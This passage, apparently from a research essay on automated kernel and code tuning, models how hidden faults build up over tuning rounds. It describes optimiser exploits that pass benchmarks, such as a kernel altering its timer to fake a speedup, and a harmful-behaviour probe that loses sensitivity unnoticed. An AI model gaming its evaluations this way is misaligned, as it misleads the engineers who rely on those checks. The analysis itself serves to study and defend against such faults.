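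A simple model shows why this difference matters for the conclusion. Let *H* be the number of hidden faults in the infrastructure. Each round of tuning adds *a* new faults, and checks remove a share *r* of the existing ones. Each hidden fault also lets through *b* extra faults per round, by weakening the tests. The number after the next round is

*H*′ = *H* + *a* + *bH* − *rH*.

If *b* is zero, the number of hidden faults levels off at *a* / *r*. With one new fault every two rounds and checks that find a quarter of the old ones each time, that is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. If *b* is 0.05, the number levels off at 0.5 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 2.5. The number grows without limit only if *b* is at least as large as *r*, so that old faults let in new ones at least as fast as checks remove them.

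Accumulation in the weak sense, a standing stock of undetected faults, therefore requires only the first three premises and imperfect checks. The alarming version, in which errors cause more errors, also requires a large *b*. The documented cases give no estimate of *b*, and the nearest evidence comes from within single searches, where an accepted exploit can become the starting point for later candidates, as Lin and colleagues recognized. Clean test machines, fixed reference programs and judges that don't run on newly tuned code all keep *b* small.

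### What production use would miss

Real use is a second test that many exploits would fail. A kernel that altered its timer would save no machine time, and a fine-tuning script that copied the old weights would be useless for training on new data. Google's 1% reduction in training time is more convincing than a benchmark score because a false speedup in the kernel would not have shortened the training.

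Even this test needs many jobs when the expected gain is small. Suppose the speed of comparable training jobs has a standard deviation of 2%. To measure a 1% improvement with a standard error of half a percentage point, engineers would need 32 jobs with the old kernel and 32 with the new one.

Other faults can survive much longer:

| Fault in an accepted change | What the engineers would see |
|---|---|
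| Fake speedup | No saving in machine time |
| Too much memory use | Crashed jobs |
| Small numerical errors | Perhaps a slightly worse model, with no obvious cause |
| Cache taken from neighbours | A faster service, and slower ones elsewhere |
| Risk of losing data in a power failure | Nothing until the power fails |
| Probe that misses some harmful behaviour | Fewer alarms |

Numerical errors are hard to trace because a company rarely trains the same large model twice. If a new model does slightly worse than expected, the cause could be the data, the training settings or one of many changes to the code. Engineers can test a new kernel by training small models with and without it, but some errors build up only in larger models or longer runs.

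The faulty probe is the most troubling entry because fewer alarms could mean either that the model behaves better or that the probe has become less sensitive. Production data is not labelled to show which behaviour is harmful, so someone has to test the probe on known examples of harmful behaviour that were not used to design it.

### Shorter rounds of tuning

Automated tuning also lets engineers change their systems more often. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel at Google from weeks of expert work to days of automated testing. A faster pace could make hidden faults more common, because some faults take time to show up in production. Suppose engineers find 3% of the remaining faults each week. They would find about 26% of the old faults during a ten-week round of tuning, but only about 14% during a five-week round. If one new fault appeared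 every two rounds, the number of hidden faults would level off at about 3.5 with five-week rounds, compared with 1.9 with ten-week rounds, even if no fault made another harder to detect.
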